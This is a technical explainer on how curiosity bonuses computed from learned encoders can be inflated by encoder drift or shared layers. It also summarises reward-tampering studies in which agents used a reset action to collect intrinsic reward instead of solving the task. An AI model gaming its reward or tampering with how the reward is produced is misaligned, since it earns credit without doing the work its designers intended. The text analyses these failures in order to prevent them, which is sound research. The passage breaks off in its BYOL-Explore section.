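# Reward hacking in curiosity bonuses computed from learned state representations

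## Exploration bonuses and the encoders that produce them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. When a task provides reward too rarely for this to work, designers often add an exploration bonus, a second reward that the agent computes itself and receives for exploring. Many of these bonuses are distances between the outputs of a neural network, which usually keeps learning while the agent does. As the network changes, its outputs can move apart and raise the bonus even though the agent has explored nothing new. This is a form of reward hacking, which means collecting reward without the behaviour the designer wanted.

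### Why designers add a bonus

The extrinsic reward is the reward that comes from the task. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) describe it in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* as a static function of the environment, meaning that it does not depend on the agent's past experience. It is sparse when it is zero at nearly every step. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so with a sparse reward it has to reach the goal by chance before training has any success to reinforce.

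Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tested an exploration bonus in a map from the game Doom with nine rooms connected by corridors. The agent earns a reward of 1 for finding a vest and 0 for everything else, and each attempt lasts at most 2,100 steps. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by an efficient route, a standard learning algorithm (A3C) reached a final mean score of 0% using the task reward alone and 100% with the bonus added. From 350 steps away, plain A3C never succeeded, while the version with the bonus got a perfect score in 66% of runs, though that figure is rough because each method had only three runs. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, found a similar result in another nine-room maze, where the agent without a bonus did not find the goal in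 any trial and agents with one typically ended up finding it every time.

The bonus has to track exploration, so giving the agent extra reward at every step is not enough. Pathak and colleagues also replaced their bonus with random numbers drawn from several distributions, and none of those agents reached the goal.

The exploration bonus also goes by the name of intrinsic reward, and it normally enters as one term of a weighted sum:

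r = r_ext + ω·r_int

Here r_ext is the extrinsic reward, r_int the intrinsic reward, and ω a weight that the designer picks. *RIDE* (Raileanu and Rocktäschel, 2020) tried seven values between 0.001 and 1 and settled on 0.1 for some tasks and 0.5 for others. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (Seo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lets the weight decay during training. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) gives a good reason to let the bonus fade: adding it changes the problem the agent is solving, and a bonus that persists can pull the final behaviour away from what is best for the task.

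In the formula, the effect of ω depends on the size of r_int. If the bonus becomes ten times larger for any reason, the agent learns as if the designer had made ω ten times larger.

### Encoders and dynamics models

The simplest measure of novelty is a count. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, a bonus of 1/√N(s) is large for a new state and smaller for a familiar one. This works when the environment has a modest number of distinct states, but it breaks down when almost every observation is unique. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot whose camera records moving trees and a clock on the wall. A smaller version of the problem occurs in MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack, where observations include a step counter, so no two observations in an episode (one attempt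 at the task) match. NovelD, an earlier method that relies on counting whole observations, failed completely in the paper's test.

Designers therefore compare compressed descriptions of states. An encoder, written φ, is a neural network that turns an observation of a state s into a vector φ(s), called the state's embedding. The encoder of Pathak and colleagues takes in four greyscale frames of 42 × 42 pixels, roughly 7,000 numbers, and returns a vector of 288. The policy is the function, usually also a neural network, that chooses the agent's actions. The bonus encoder, whose embeddings are used to compute the bonus, may or may not share layers with the policy.

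Because the states are unlabeled, the encoder is usually trained on the agent's own experience. Each step yields a state s, an action a and a next state s′, and two auxiliary networks use these triples.

An inverse dynamics model predicts the action a taken between states s and s′ from their embeddings, φ(s) and φ(s′). Its loss is −log p(a | φ(s), φ(s′)), which is small when the model gives the true action a high probability. A forward dynamics model predicts the next embedding from φ(s) and a. Its loss is ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², the squared distance between the predicted embedding φ̂(s′) and the actual one.

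The inverse model is meant to determine what the embeddings contain. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The leaves are hard to predict and make no difference to the agent. They also don't help infer which action the agent just took, so training an encoder to infer that action does not push it to represent them. However, Burda and colleagues note in their large-scale study that the encoder may also leave out things that matter but that the agent cannot immediately affect.

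In RIDE, the forward and inverse losses both train the encoder. The forward loss would not be enough on its own, because an encoder could bring it to zero by giving every state the same embedding, which would make the next embedding perfectly predictable. The inverse loss prevents this, at least where the action has a visible effect, because two identical embeddings carry no information about the action taken between them.

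In *Behavior From the Void*, Liu and Abbeel (2021) use contrastive learning instead of a dynamics model. They make two randomly altered copies of each image and train the encoder to place the copies close together and other images farther away.

### Four bonuses and a fifth

Pathak and colleagues' method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), turns the error of the forward model into the reward:

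r_int = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The agent earns most where its forward model predicts worst, which ought to be where it has little experience. (η is a scaling constant.)

Raileanu and Rocktäschel train their encoder with the same two dynamics models and then drop the prediction from the bonus. RIDE, short for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration, uses the distance between consecutive embeddings:

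r_int = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

This bonus rewards actions that change the embedding a lot, such as opening a door. N(s′) counts visits to the new state within the current episode only, and the division is meant to keep the agent from shuttling between two states whose embeddings are far apart. In a twelve-room grid world, the agent trained without the count visited at most about ten different states per episode, while the full method climbed to around a hundred. After training, the agent without the count went back and forth between two states. That agent too was collecting reward without exploring, but it did so through its actions.

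A third family stores embeddings in a memory and measures how far the current one lies from its nearest neighbours there. The plainest version is that of Seo and colleagues:

r_int = log(‖φ(s) − φ(s_k)‖ + 1)

where s_k is the k-th nearest neighbour of s in the memory (they use k = 3). A state earns a lot if the agent has stored few embeddings near it. The formula comes from statistics, where averaging the logarithms of such distances gives an estimate of entropy, a measure of how widely a set of points spreads. Seo and colleagues compute the distances with an encoder whose weights stay at their random initial values. Liu and Abbeel average over several neighbours and use their contrastive encoder, which keeps training throughout. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, empty the memory at the start of every episode, train the encoder by inverse dynamics,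 and convert the distances into an approximate visit count, so that the bonus again looks like one over the square root of a count.

The elliptical bonus of Henaff and colleagues, whose method goes by the name E3B, compares the current embedding with all earlier ones in the episode at once:

r_int = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), with C = Σᵢ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the earlier states of the episode, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that makes C invertible. The bonus is high when φ(s) points in a direction that few earlier embeddings share. If the environment has finitely many states and the encoder gives each one a vector with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, C is a diagonal matrix of visit counts, each with λ added. The bonus is then 1/(N(s) + λ), which is close to 1/N(s). With a learned encoder, the same formula gives something like a count for states that never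 repeat exactly.

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues describe random network distillation (RND), which uses two networks. The first keeps its random initial weights, and the second is trained to reproduce the first's outputs on observations the agent has met. The agent's exploration bonus is the squared error between the two outputs. This error tends to be large on observations unlike those the second network has trained on, and it shrinks as the network trains on more observations like them.

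### The warning in the RIDE paper

The scale of each of the four formulas built on φ depends on φ, so it can change during a run if the encoder is learned. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a prediction-error bonus changes over time: the forward model improves, as intended, and the features themselves change as they are learned. They say designers should minimize the second kind of change because a shifting reward is hard to learn from.

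"RIDE: Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration for Procedurally-Generated Environments" keeps the policy's training signal away from the bonus encoder, because the agent could otherwise raise its own bonus artificially by building representations of states "with large distances among themselves, without grounding them in environment observations". The agent can increase ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ by doing something that changes its surroundings. If the loss that favours high reward could also adjust the weights of φ, the embeddings of s and s′ might move apart while the agent behaved as before. Inflation here means a rise in the bonus caused by a change in the encoder and not by a change in what the agent does. A distance is grounded if it is determined by some difference between the states in the environment.

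The paper gives this as a reason for its design but has no experiment that tests it. The ablations in its appendix (runs with a component taken out) remove the episodic count and a term that keeps the policy's choices random, but none of them lets the policy loss reach the bonus encoder. The paper comes closest to evidence in a short list of variants that did not work, where Raileanu and Rocktäschel report that a common representation for the policy and the embeddings "proved to be ineffective". They give no learning curve or score for this variant and don't report how far apart the embeddings were.

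That remark is consistent with the warning, but equally consistent with more ordinary explanations. Features that are good for choosing actions may be poor for measuring novelty, or two losses training the same network may interfere with each other. They also don't explain how the policy loss would push the embeddings apart. The mechanism isn't obvious, because most learning algorithms treat the reward as a plain number and don't backpropagate through it into the network that produced it.

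### The noisy-TV problem

In the noisy-TV problem, a better-known failure of exploration bonuses, an agent rewarded for prediction error gets stuck on a source of randomness, such as a television showing static, because it can never learn to predict the next frame and so the bonus never runs out. In Caron and colleagues' terms, the bonus rewards aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment itself, as if it were epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove. Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze, along with an action that switches it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. An inverse-dynamics encoder helps against some noise. The agent of Pathak and colleagues still got a perfect score with white noise over 40% of its view, but it had no influence on that noise. When Raileanu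 and Rocktäschel added a ball that takes on a random colour whenever the agent performs a particular action, the performance of ICM dropped. The likely reason is that the change of colour reveals which action the agent took, so training encourages the encoder to represent the colour even though it is unpredictable.

With the television, the spurious reward comes from the environment. Burda and colleagues ran the maze experiment with two encoders, one trained by inverse dynamics and one frozen at random weights, and the television hindered both agents. A frozen encoder cannot change its embeddings, so inflation did not contribute to the second agent's difficulty.

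With inflation, the spurious reward comes from the agent's own network, so it can occur even in an entirely predictable environment, and removing the television from the maze would not prevent it. Under RIDE's formula, an agent could walk the same corridor in every episode, with the same outcome at every step, and earn more reward late in training than early in training because updates to the encoder had moved the embeddings of those positions apart.

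## How a bonus can rise without new exploration

### Three positions on a line

A change in the encoder can raise the bonus even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. Suppose an environment has three positions on a line, 0, 1 and 2, and the encoder has a single positive weight w and gives position s the embedding φ(s) = w·s. If the bonus is RIDE's distance without the visit count, |φ(s′) − φ(s)|, each step to a neighbouring position gives a bonus of w. An agent that takes ten such steps receives a total of 10 if w = 1 and 20 if w = 2.

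When w doubles, all moves still earn equal bonuses, so with no task reward the best behaviour stays the same. With a task reward, it can change. Suppose ω is 1 and the agent can spend the ten steps either walking about or standing still to complete a task with a reward of 15. Walking earns 10 at w = 1, so the task is better, but it earns 20 at w = 2, so walking is better. Doubling ω instead would have the same effect.

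An encoder can also stretch some distances more than others. Suppose training moves only the embedding of position 2, so that φ(0) = 0, φ(1) = 1 and φ(2) = 4. A step between 0 and 1 still gives a bonus of 1, but a step between 1 and 2 now gives 3. Starting from 0, an agent that sweeps back and forth along the whole line receives a total bonus of 20 in ten steps. One that goes to 1 and then shuttles between 1 and 2 receives 28. With even spacing, both would receive 10. The agent therefore has a reason never to return to 0, and no choice of ω can remove it, because ω scales the bonus for every move equally.

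RIDE's division by √N(s′) weakens this preference but doesn't remove it. The agent has to visit position 2 nine times in an episode before the bonus for stepping there is as small as the bonus for a first visit to a position one unit away.

### The gradient when the reward has trained weights

Why would training make w grow? Let θ stand for all the trained weights, in the policy and in the encoder. A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, p_θ(τ) is its probability, and R_θ(τ) is its return, the total reward collected along it. Training tries to increase the expected return:

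J(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ)·R_θ(τ)

Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two terms. Since ∇p = p·∇log p, they are:

∇J = E[R_θ(τ)·∇log p_θ(τ)] + E[∇R_θ(τ)]

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probabilities for the actions, and the environment's probabilities for the next states. In a real environment only the policy's part depends on θ, which leaves:

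∇J = E[R_θ·Σ ∇log π_θ(a|s)] + E[Σ ∇r_θ(s, a, s′)]

where the sums run over the steps of the episode. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, prove the general version of this formula. The first term makes actions more likely if high returns followed them. The second changes the reward function itself, in whatever direction makes the experience already collected pay more. Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, describe it as the direct influence of θ on the total through differentiable paths.

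On the line, an agent that takes ten steps has J = 10w. If the policy does not use w, the first term adds nothing to the gradient for w and the second adds 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update raises w from 1 to 2 and doubles the bonus.

Ordinary policy-gradient code never computes the second term. It minimises the loss −Â·log π_θ(a|s), where the advantage Â measures how much better the return was than expected. The code treats Â as a plain number, so differentiating the loss gives only the first term. One attraction of the method, as Schulman and colleagues point out, is that it needs only sampled values of the reward, not its derivatives, so it works even when the reward is a black box. Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Predictive Models*, compute a bonus with a learned encoder, add it to the game score, and store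 the sum in a memory. When the policy later learns from that memory, no gradient connects the stored sum to the encoder.

When the quantity that multiplies log π depends on θ, programmers can apply a stop-gradient to it so that this dependence adds no unintended gradient. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) does this for language models.

The effect of forgetting the stop-gradient depends on the form of the loss. With the loss −Â·log π, the leaked part of the update is log π·∇Â. For discrete actions, log π is never positive, so the leak pushes the advantages down, and the bonus with them. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. Because that ratio is positive, the same mistake pushes the bonus up, at least if the code doesn't normalise the advantages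 within each batch.

This limits the RIDE paper's warning that the agent could maximise its bonus by spreading out its embeddings. Raileanu and Rocktäschel trained their agents with IMPALA, whose policy loss has the form −Â·log π, with  treated as a constant. Even if they had let that loss reach the bonus encoder, it would have contained no term that favours larger distances between embeddings, and a gradient that accidentally leaked through  would have shrunk those distances. The warning is literally true only where training differentiates the reward and also updates the encoder, though embeddings can still spread for other reasons.

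### Differentiating the reward through the encoder

The second term does appear in some model-based reinforcement learning, where the agent trains a network (a world model) to predict the consequences of its actions and learns a policy from those predictions. Dreamer, the method in *Dream to Control* (2019), improves the policy by sending gradients of the return back through predicted states, rewards and values. If the reward were an embedding distance and the same optimiser could also change the encoder, it would increase that distance directly.

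Dreamer's successor, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), holds the world model fixed while the policy learns, so gradients from the policy and its value estimates do not change the representations. Gradients can pass through a network without changing it, so they can inflate the bonus by altering the representations only if the optimiser also updates that network's weights.

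Some skill discovery methods do update them. In skill discovery, an agent learns many distinct behaviours, each labelled by a vector z, without any task reward. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) rewards the agent with (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz, which is large when the embedding moves far in the direction of z. The method trains the policy on this reward with a standard algorithm and trains φ by gradient descent to increase the same quantity. One optimiser follows the first term of the formula above and another follows the second.

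Park and colleagues arrived at this objective by removing a safeguard. The earlier objective they started from was −½‖z − (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))‖², where s₀ and s_T are the first and last states of an episode. Expanding the square gives, up to a constant:

(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))ᵀz − ½‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖²

*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) starts from a reward that compares a skill vector z with the change in a learned state embedding φ. If the embedding moves a distance d in the direction of z, the reward is d·‖z‖ − d²/2, plus a term that doesn't depend on d, and it peaks at d = ‖z‖. The paper drops d²/2 to favour skills that travel far. The remaining term grows with d without limit, so the paper notes that training could maximise it by sending φ(s_T), the embedding of the final state, to infinity, regardless of where the agent ended up. It therefore adds a constraint that two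 embeddings may be no farther apart than the states themselves. *METRA* (2023) later limited the distance by the number of steps between the states. The formula alone shows that the RIDE paper's warning applies here: an agent could raise its bonus by learning embeddings that are far apart, without grounding them in what it observes.

A world model can also inflate the return through the first term. When the agent trains inside the model, a learned network outputs the next-state probabilities, so ∇log p_θ(τ) includes a gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Following that gradient makes the model assign higher probability to high-return outcomes, even if the rewards don't depend on θ. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) uses this effect to encourage exploration.

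*Mismatched No More* (2021) derives the size of the bias when a model and a policy train on a shared objective. The best model under that objective gives each trajectory a probability proportional to its true probability times its return. If two trajectories are equally likely and return 1 and 3, the model gives them probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, so the expected return in the model is 2.5 instead of 2. The paper corrects for this by also changing the reward, which keeps the model's estimate below the true value. A stop-gradient on the reward would not remove this bias, because the bias comes from the probabilities the model assigns to trajectories.

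### Layers shared with the policy

In many agents, the policy and the bonus share a trunk, a set of common layers beneath their separate output layers. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), for example, trains a language model with a novelty bonus computed from the model's internal representation. When the policy loss updates the trunk, the embeddings used to compute the bonus also change, even though the loss contains no derivative of the bonus.

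A policy with two actions shows how this can raise distances. Let the policy head give each action a a score v_a·φ(s), and turn the scores into probabilities in the usual way. The gradient of log π(left|s) with respect to the embedding is then:

π(right|s)·(v_left − v_right)

If left is the best action in state s and right is the best action in the next state s′, training pushes φ(s) along v_left − v_right and φ(s′) in the opposite direction. The two embeddings end up on opposite sides of the boundary between the actions, which makes it easy for the head to choose a different action in each state. If the same action is best in both states, the embeddings move the same way and the distance between them may hardly change. The bonus therefore grows where the policy switches actions, whether or not the states there are new.

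The value head, which many algorithms train to predict the coming return, gives a more worrying result. It often shares a trunk with the policy. At position 1 on the line, φ(1) = w, so a value head with a single weight u predicts u·w. If the agent has ten steps left and each gives a reward of w, the true return is 10w. Training reduces ½(u·w − 10w)² and treats the 10w as a constant.

While the prediction is too low, the gradient raises both u and w. But a larger w also raises the next return, so the target moves up as the prediction approaches it. For small update steps, w² − u² stays constant. Starting from w = 1 and u = 0, training therefore stops at u = 10 and w = √101, which is about 10.05. The bonus for ten steps rises from 10 to about 100 with no change in behaviour.

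This derivation is for a network with two weights. In a real network, other layers could absorb much of the growth, and a different starting point could prevent it altogether (with u = 10 at the start, nothing changes). The derivation does show that a shared trunk can produce a large and systematic rise while every reward is a constant. A stop-gradient on the reward would not help, but giving the bonus an encoder that the policy and value losses do not train would.

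Raileanu and Rocktäschel's design makes more sense as protection against this side effect than against an agent that maximises distances. They also report briefly that a shared representation worked badly, which fits this interpretation.

### The encoder's own training loss

A separate encoder still changes while it trains. With two possible actions, the inverse dynamics loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin by which the correct action's score exceeds the other's. If the final layer is linear, doubling every embedding doubles m, and doubling m from 2 to 4 lowers the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. The loss never reaches zero, so even after the model mostly predicts the right action, training can keep lowering the loss by making the embeddings larger.

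In RIDE, the forward dynamics loss discourages large embeddings. It is the squared error between the predicted and actual embeddings of the next state, so doubling the scale of the embeddings quadruples the loss if the relative error stays the same. This effect weakens as the forward model improves. The size of the embeddings depends on how the designer weights the forward and inverse dynamics losses, and designers don't choose those weights to control the size of the bonus.

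Contrastive losses move embeddings apart by design. The encoder in *SuS* (2026) places states close together if similar sequences of actions follow them and pushes other states apart. Similarity therefore depends on the current policy, so distances between familiar states can change because the agent has learned to act differently in them.

Burda and colleagues write that good features should be compact, contain enough information and be stable. Of the four kinds they compared, raw pixels and frozen random features are stable, unlike features from inverse dynamics or from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. They suggest that stability is one reason random features did so well in their experiments. *Exploratory State Representation Learning* (2021) describes a problem that instability causes for the policy, which has to unlearn its preference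 for places whose bonus has worn off. Its method trains two exploring policies in parallel and regularly resets the one with the lower bonus.

Some evidence also suggests that drift can be harmless. Stadie and colleagues retrained their encoder every five epochs of 50,000 observations while the agent learned to play Atari games. They acknowledged that the bonus made the learning problem non-stationary but did not find this to be a major issue in practice. To compute the bonus, they divided the prediction error by the largest error so far and shrank the result over time, so a lasting increase in the scale of the embeddings could not have raised it for long.

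Raileanu and Rocktäschel plotted the average bonus of RIDE and three other methods during training in a twelve-room maze. The bonuses of ICM, RND and a count-based method fell to very low values early on. RIDE's bonus kept changing and was still higher than the others after 100 million frames. They present this as an advantage because the agent keeps an incentive to act on its surroundings. But growing embeddings would also keep the bonus high, and the two explanations can't be distinguished from the curve alone.

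### A policy that seeks out widely separated inputs

The policy can also raise the bonus without the encoder changing, by visiting states that the encoder happens to place far apart. The agent's behaviour changes, so this isn't inflation in the strict sense. But it is how uneven stretching leads to bad behaviour, as with the agent that shuttles between positions 1 and 2.

Learned encoders separate some transitions far more than others. After training in seven-room mazes, the RIDE agent of Raileanu and Rocktäschel received an average bonus of 0.0490 for opening a door, 0.0181 for moving forward and 0.0071 for turning. ICM gave between 0.0052 and 0.0056 for all three. The larger bonus for doors is useful in these mazes because doors lead to new rooms. In a building full of light switches, an encoder that put "on" and "off" far apart could make the bonus for flicking a switch just as large.

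A policy that optimises such a reward perfectly may do worse at exploration than one that optimises it badly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) studies this in small environments with known solutions. In one, an agent can keep earning a prediction reward by keeping a display of random output active, although the output is already known to be random and the agent learns nothing about the world from it. The paper also examines a reward for unpredictable actions and next states. In a three-state example, every policy that is optimal under this reward goes to an uninformative random state and stays there. Freezing an encoder would not remove this incentive.

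### Prediction errors and distances

Changes in the encoder affect some bonuses very differently from others. The table below shows how each bonus changes if every embedding doubles in magnitude and the agent behaves exactly as before. The results follow from the formulas and assume that any stored embeddings are recomputed with the new encoder.

| Bonus | Effect of doubling every embedding |
|---|---|
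| ICM (prediction error) | Four times as large, if the forward model's errors grow in proportion |
| RIDE (distance between consecutive embeddings) | Twice as large |
| Logarithm of a nearest-neighbour distance | Rises by at most log 2, about 0.69 |
| E3B (elliptical bonus) | Four times as large in a direction new to the episode, almost unchanged in a well-covered one |

For ICM this is only the immediate effect. The bonus is proportional to the forward model's loss, so further training lowers it. If the forward loss also trains the encoder, it can lower the bonus both by moving the predictions towards the embeddings and by making the embeddings easier to predict. If the encoder collapses to a single embedding for all states, the bonus vanishes even in places the agent has never seen. ICM's bonus can still rise after a sudden change in the encoder, until the forward model learns to predict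 the new embeddings.

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) uses a related bonus, the disagreement between several models that predict the same thing. With enough data, the models all converge on the average outcome, so training again lowers the bonus, eventually to zero, even where the environment is random.

No loss directly trains the distance bonus, ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖, to be small, and a perfect forward model does not reduce it. Raileanu and Rocktäschel consider this an advantage because the difference between consecutive embeddings is unlikely to go to zero during training. But without a loss that directly shrinks the distance, the bonus also has no upper limit, apart from any that the encoder's losses or architecture impose.

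### Reward tampering and the reset action

AI safety researchers have studied a broader version of this problem. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) define reward tampering as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. They distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information that function receives about the environment. They exclude gaming, where an agent exploits a badly chosen reward function but leaves the process alone. By this definition, an agent that seeks out inputs that a fixed encoder separates widely is gaming.

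The paper's main example is a grid world where the agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. One tile sets the reward for each rock and another sets the reward for each diamond. The agent can switch either value between −1 and +1 by standing on its tile. An agent that maximises its reward sets both to +1 and then pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

The encoder's weights resemble those tiles because they are parameters of the reward function. In the grid world, however, the agent changes the values by walking onto a tile, while with inflation the training algorithm changes the weights and the agent need not do anything special. The agent's actions do affect the encoder indirectly, because they determine which data it trains on. But if the encoder stays fixed while the agent collects a batch of episodes, no action can increase its own return by changing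 the encoder, so a policy gradient does not reinforce actions for that effect. If the encoder is updated during an episode, an action can increase its own return this way and be reinforced for it.

One solution that Everitt and colleagues discuss is to have the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function, so that under certain assumptions it gains nothing by altering later ones. Policy-gradient code that treats rewards as constants has a similar effect because it improves the policy under the current reward function. The policy loss then doesn't push that function toward higher rewards, but the encoder's own loss or updates to a shared trunk can still change it.

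The clearest recent experiments on tampering with an intrinsic reward do not use an encoder. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, gave agents a set of artificial needs and rewarded them for relieving those needs by seeing new views, picking up or dropping objects, and operating doors or boxes. An automated search chose how much each event was worth. Metoyer then retrained agents from scratch with an added action that reset all needs to zero and rewarded the agent for the full reduction. This is input tampering because the action changes the needs that the reward function takes as input, not the function itself.

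The task was to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. All 20 training runs solved it without the reset action, but only four did when the action was available, and the success rate averaged over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Agents trained on the task reward alone averaged 0.286, although those runs used different random seeds. While the success rate fell, the intrinsic reward per episode rose slightly, from 0.592 to 0.637, close to its maximum of about 0.640.

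*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), an earlier study by the same author, found the same pattern with a hand-designed reward. Only 2 of 80 runs solved the task when a reset action was available, compared with 71 of 80 when it wasn't. Solving the task still earned the most reward. An episode without a solution could earn at most 0.75, while a solution that also used the reset earned at least 1.462 on all 200 sampled layouts. In two of the four settings, the agents pressed the reset button less often than random behaviour would, and in all four their choice of actions stayed close to random. The easy reward seems to have kept them from learning the task. When each press reduced the reward by 0.1, all 20 runs solved it.

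In both studies the intrinsic reward had an upper limit, because it was the difference between the agent's needs before and after each step. Such differences cancel over an episode, except for the first and last values. Distances between embeddings don't cancel, because they are never negative. On the line, ten steps back and forth between positions 0 and 1 earn a total bonus of 10w, whereas the signed differences φ(s′) − φ(s) would add up to zero. Without a visit count, the total therefore grows with both the number of steps and w.

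## Giving the bonus its own encoder, separate from the policy

A designer can rule out one cause of inflation by sharing no trained weights between the policy and the bonus. In this design, which RIDE uses, the policy's gradients cannot change the embeddings that the bonus measures.

### Which loss trains which weights

RIDE has four groups of weights: θ_π for the policy and its value estimate, θ_emb for the bonus encoder φ, θ_fw for the forward dynamics model and θ_inv for the inverse dynamics model. Raileanu and Rocktäschel write the training problem as a single minimisation over all four:

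min [ ω_π·L_RL(θ_π) + ω_fw·L_fw(θ_fw, θ_emb) + ω_inv·L_inv(θ_inv, θ_emb) ]

L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, which trains the policy and the value estimate. L_fw and L_inv are the losses of the two dynamics models, and the three coefficients set how much each loss counts.

Although this looks like one joint problem, it splits into two. L_RL does not contain θ_emb, so the gradient for the encoder is

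ω_fw·∇L_fw + ω_inv·∇L_inv

and the reward contributes nothing to it. Two optimisers running side by side would do the same job, provided the code doesn't clip all the gradients together. If the policy used φ as its own representation, the encoder's gradient would gain a third term, ω_π·∇L_RL, and the side effects of policy and value training would enter through it.

The rewards inside L_RL do depend on φ, but the notation leaves this out because the training code treats them as fixed numbers.

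E3B, by Henaff and colleagues, also uses a separate encoder. The agent plays an episode, and the code computes a bonus at each step and adds it to the task reward. A policy gradient update trains the policy on these sums, and then the inverse dynamics loss updates the encoder φ using the same transitions. All the bonuses in an episode therefore come from one version of the encoder.

### Why the policy does not use φ

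In RIDE, the reinforcement learning loss never trains the bonus encoder φ, and the policy never receives φ(s) as an input. The policy learns its own representation ψ(s), which in the grid-world experiments comes from three convolutional layers and a 256-unit recurrent layer.

The warning about ungrounded distances justifies only the first of these choices. A policy could read φ(s) through a stop-gradient without its loss changing the embeddings. Raileanu and Rocktäschel also kept φ out of the policy because they tried a shared representation and found it ineffective. They don't explain why, but one possible cause is that, as they note, the encoder has no incentive to represent things the agent cannot influence, and a policy may need those things. In one of their test environments, the agent must cross a grid while avoiding obstacles that move on their own, and it loses a point if it hits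 one. An inverse dynamics model can infer the agent's action without tracking the obstacles, so φ may not encode where they are. The RIDE agent, whose policy has its own encoder ψ, learned to avoid them.

A policy that took φ as input would also have to keep adapting while the encoder trained, because the same state would produce different inputs from one week to the next.

A separate bonus encoder adds a second network to run. Henaff and colleagues found that E3B was 1.5 to 2 times slower than the methods they compared it with, because their code ran an extra pass through the bonus encoder on CPUs. They think a different implementation could avoid some of this slowdown.

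### A separate head is not enough

Designers can save most of that cost by giving the bonus its own head on a trunk that it shares with the policy. Let h(s) be the trunk's output and G the bonus head, which is a matrix if the head is linear. The embedding is then φ(s) = G·h(s), and the distance between consecutive embeddings is:

‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ = ‖G·(h(s′) − h(s))‖

The reinforcement learning loss trains the trunk but not G, so it can still change the bonus by changing h(s′) − h(s), which is G's input.

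In the example with three positions on a line, adding a bonus head with one weight g to the trunk h(s) = w·s makes the bonus for each step g·w. Training the value head drove w from 1 to about 10 in the earlier derivation, so with g fixed at 1, the bonus still rises tenfold. Training g might not help. To cancel the growth, g would have to fall to about 0.1, and the inverse dynamics loss does not push it down, since larger embeddings make that loss easier to lower. A forward dynamics loss does push g down, but the decrease need not match the growth in w.

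A stop-gradient between the trunk and the bonus head keeps the dynamics losses from changing the policy's features, but it doesn't protect the bonus, because the reinforcement learning loss is then the only loss that trains the trunk. Placing the stop-gradient between the trunk and the policy and value heads does protect the bonus, but the policy then has to use features trained for the dynamics models. RIDE avoids this by learning a separate encoder, ψ, for the policy.

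| Arrangement | What trains the layers that produce φ | Can a policy or value gradient move φ? |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus head on a shared trunk | Reinforcement learning loss and dynamics losses | Yes |
| The same, with a stop-gradient under the bonus head | Reinforcement learning loss (trunk), dynamics losses (head) | Yes |
| The same, with a stop-gradient under the policy and value heads | Dynamics losses | No |
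| Separate encoder | Dynamics losses | No |

Even in the last two rows the policy still affects φ indirectly, because it decides which experience the encoder trains on.

RLlib, the reinforcement learning library in the open-source distributed computing framework Ray, has a curiosity module that keeps the bonus's encoder fully separate from the policy. The module implements the Intrinsic Curiosity Module of Pathak and colleagues. Its feature network uses the same architecture settings as the policy by default but has its own weights, and a separate optimiser trains it together with the two dynamics models.

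This code creates the policy's optimiser before attaching the curiosity networks to the policy's model, so that the policy's optimiser never holds their weights. The order matters, and a comment in capitals flags it. The PyTorch version also detaches the prediction error, which is PyTorch's form of a stop-gradient, and converts it to plain numbers before adding it to the reward. In any codebase, a reviewer can check without running the code which weights each optimiser holds and whether the reward still carries a gradient when it reaches the policy loss.

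### Slowly updated copies in BYOL-Explore

Some methods compute the bonus with a second copy of the encoder that changes only slowly. Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, train an online encoder by gradient descent and keep a target encoder that receives no gradients. After each training step, the target's weights move a little towards the online weights:

θ_target ← α·θ_target + (1 − α)·θ_online, with α = 0.99

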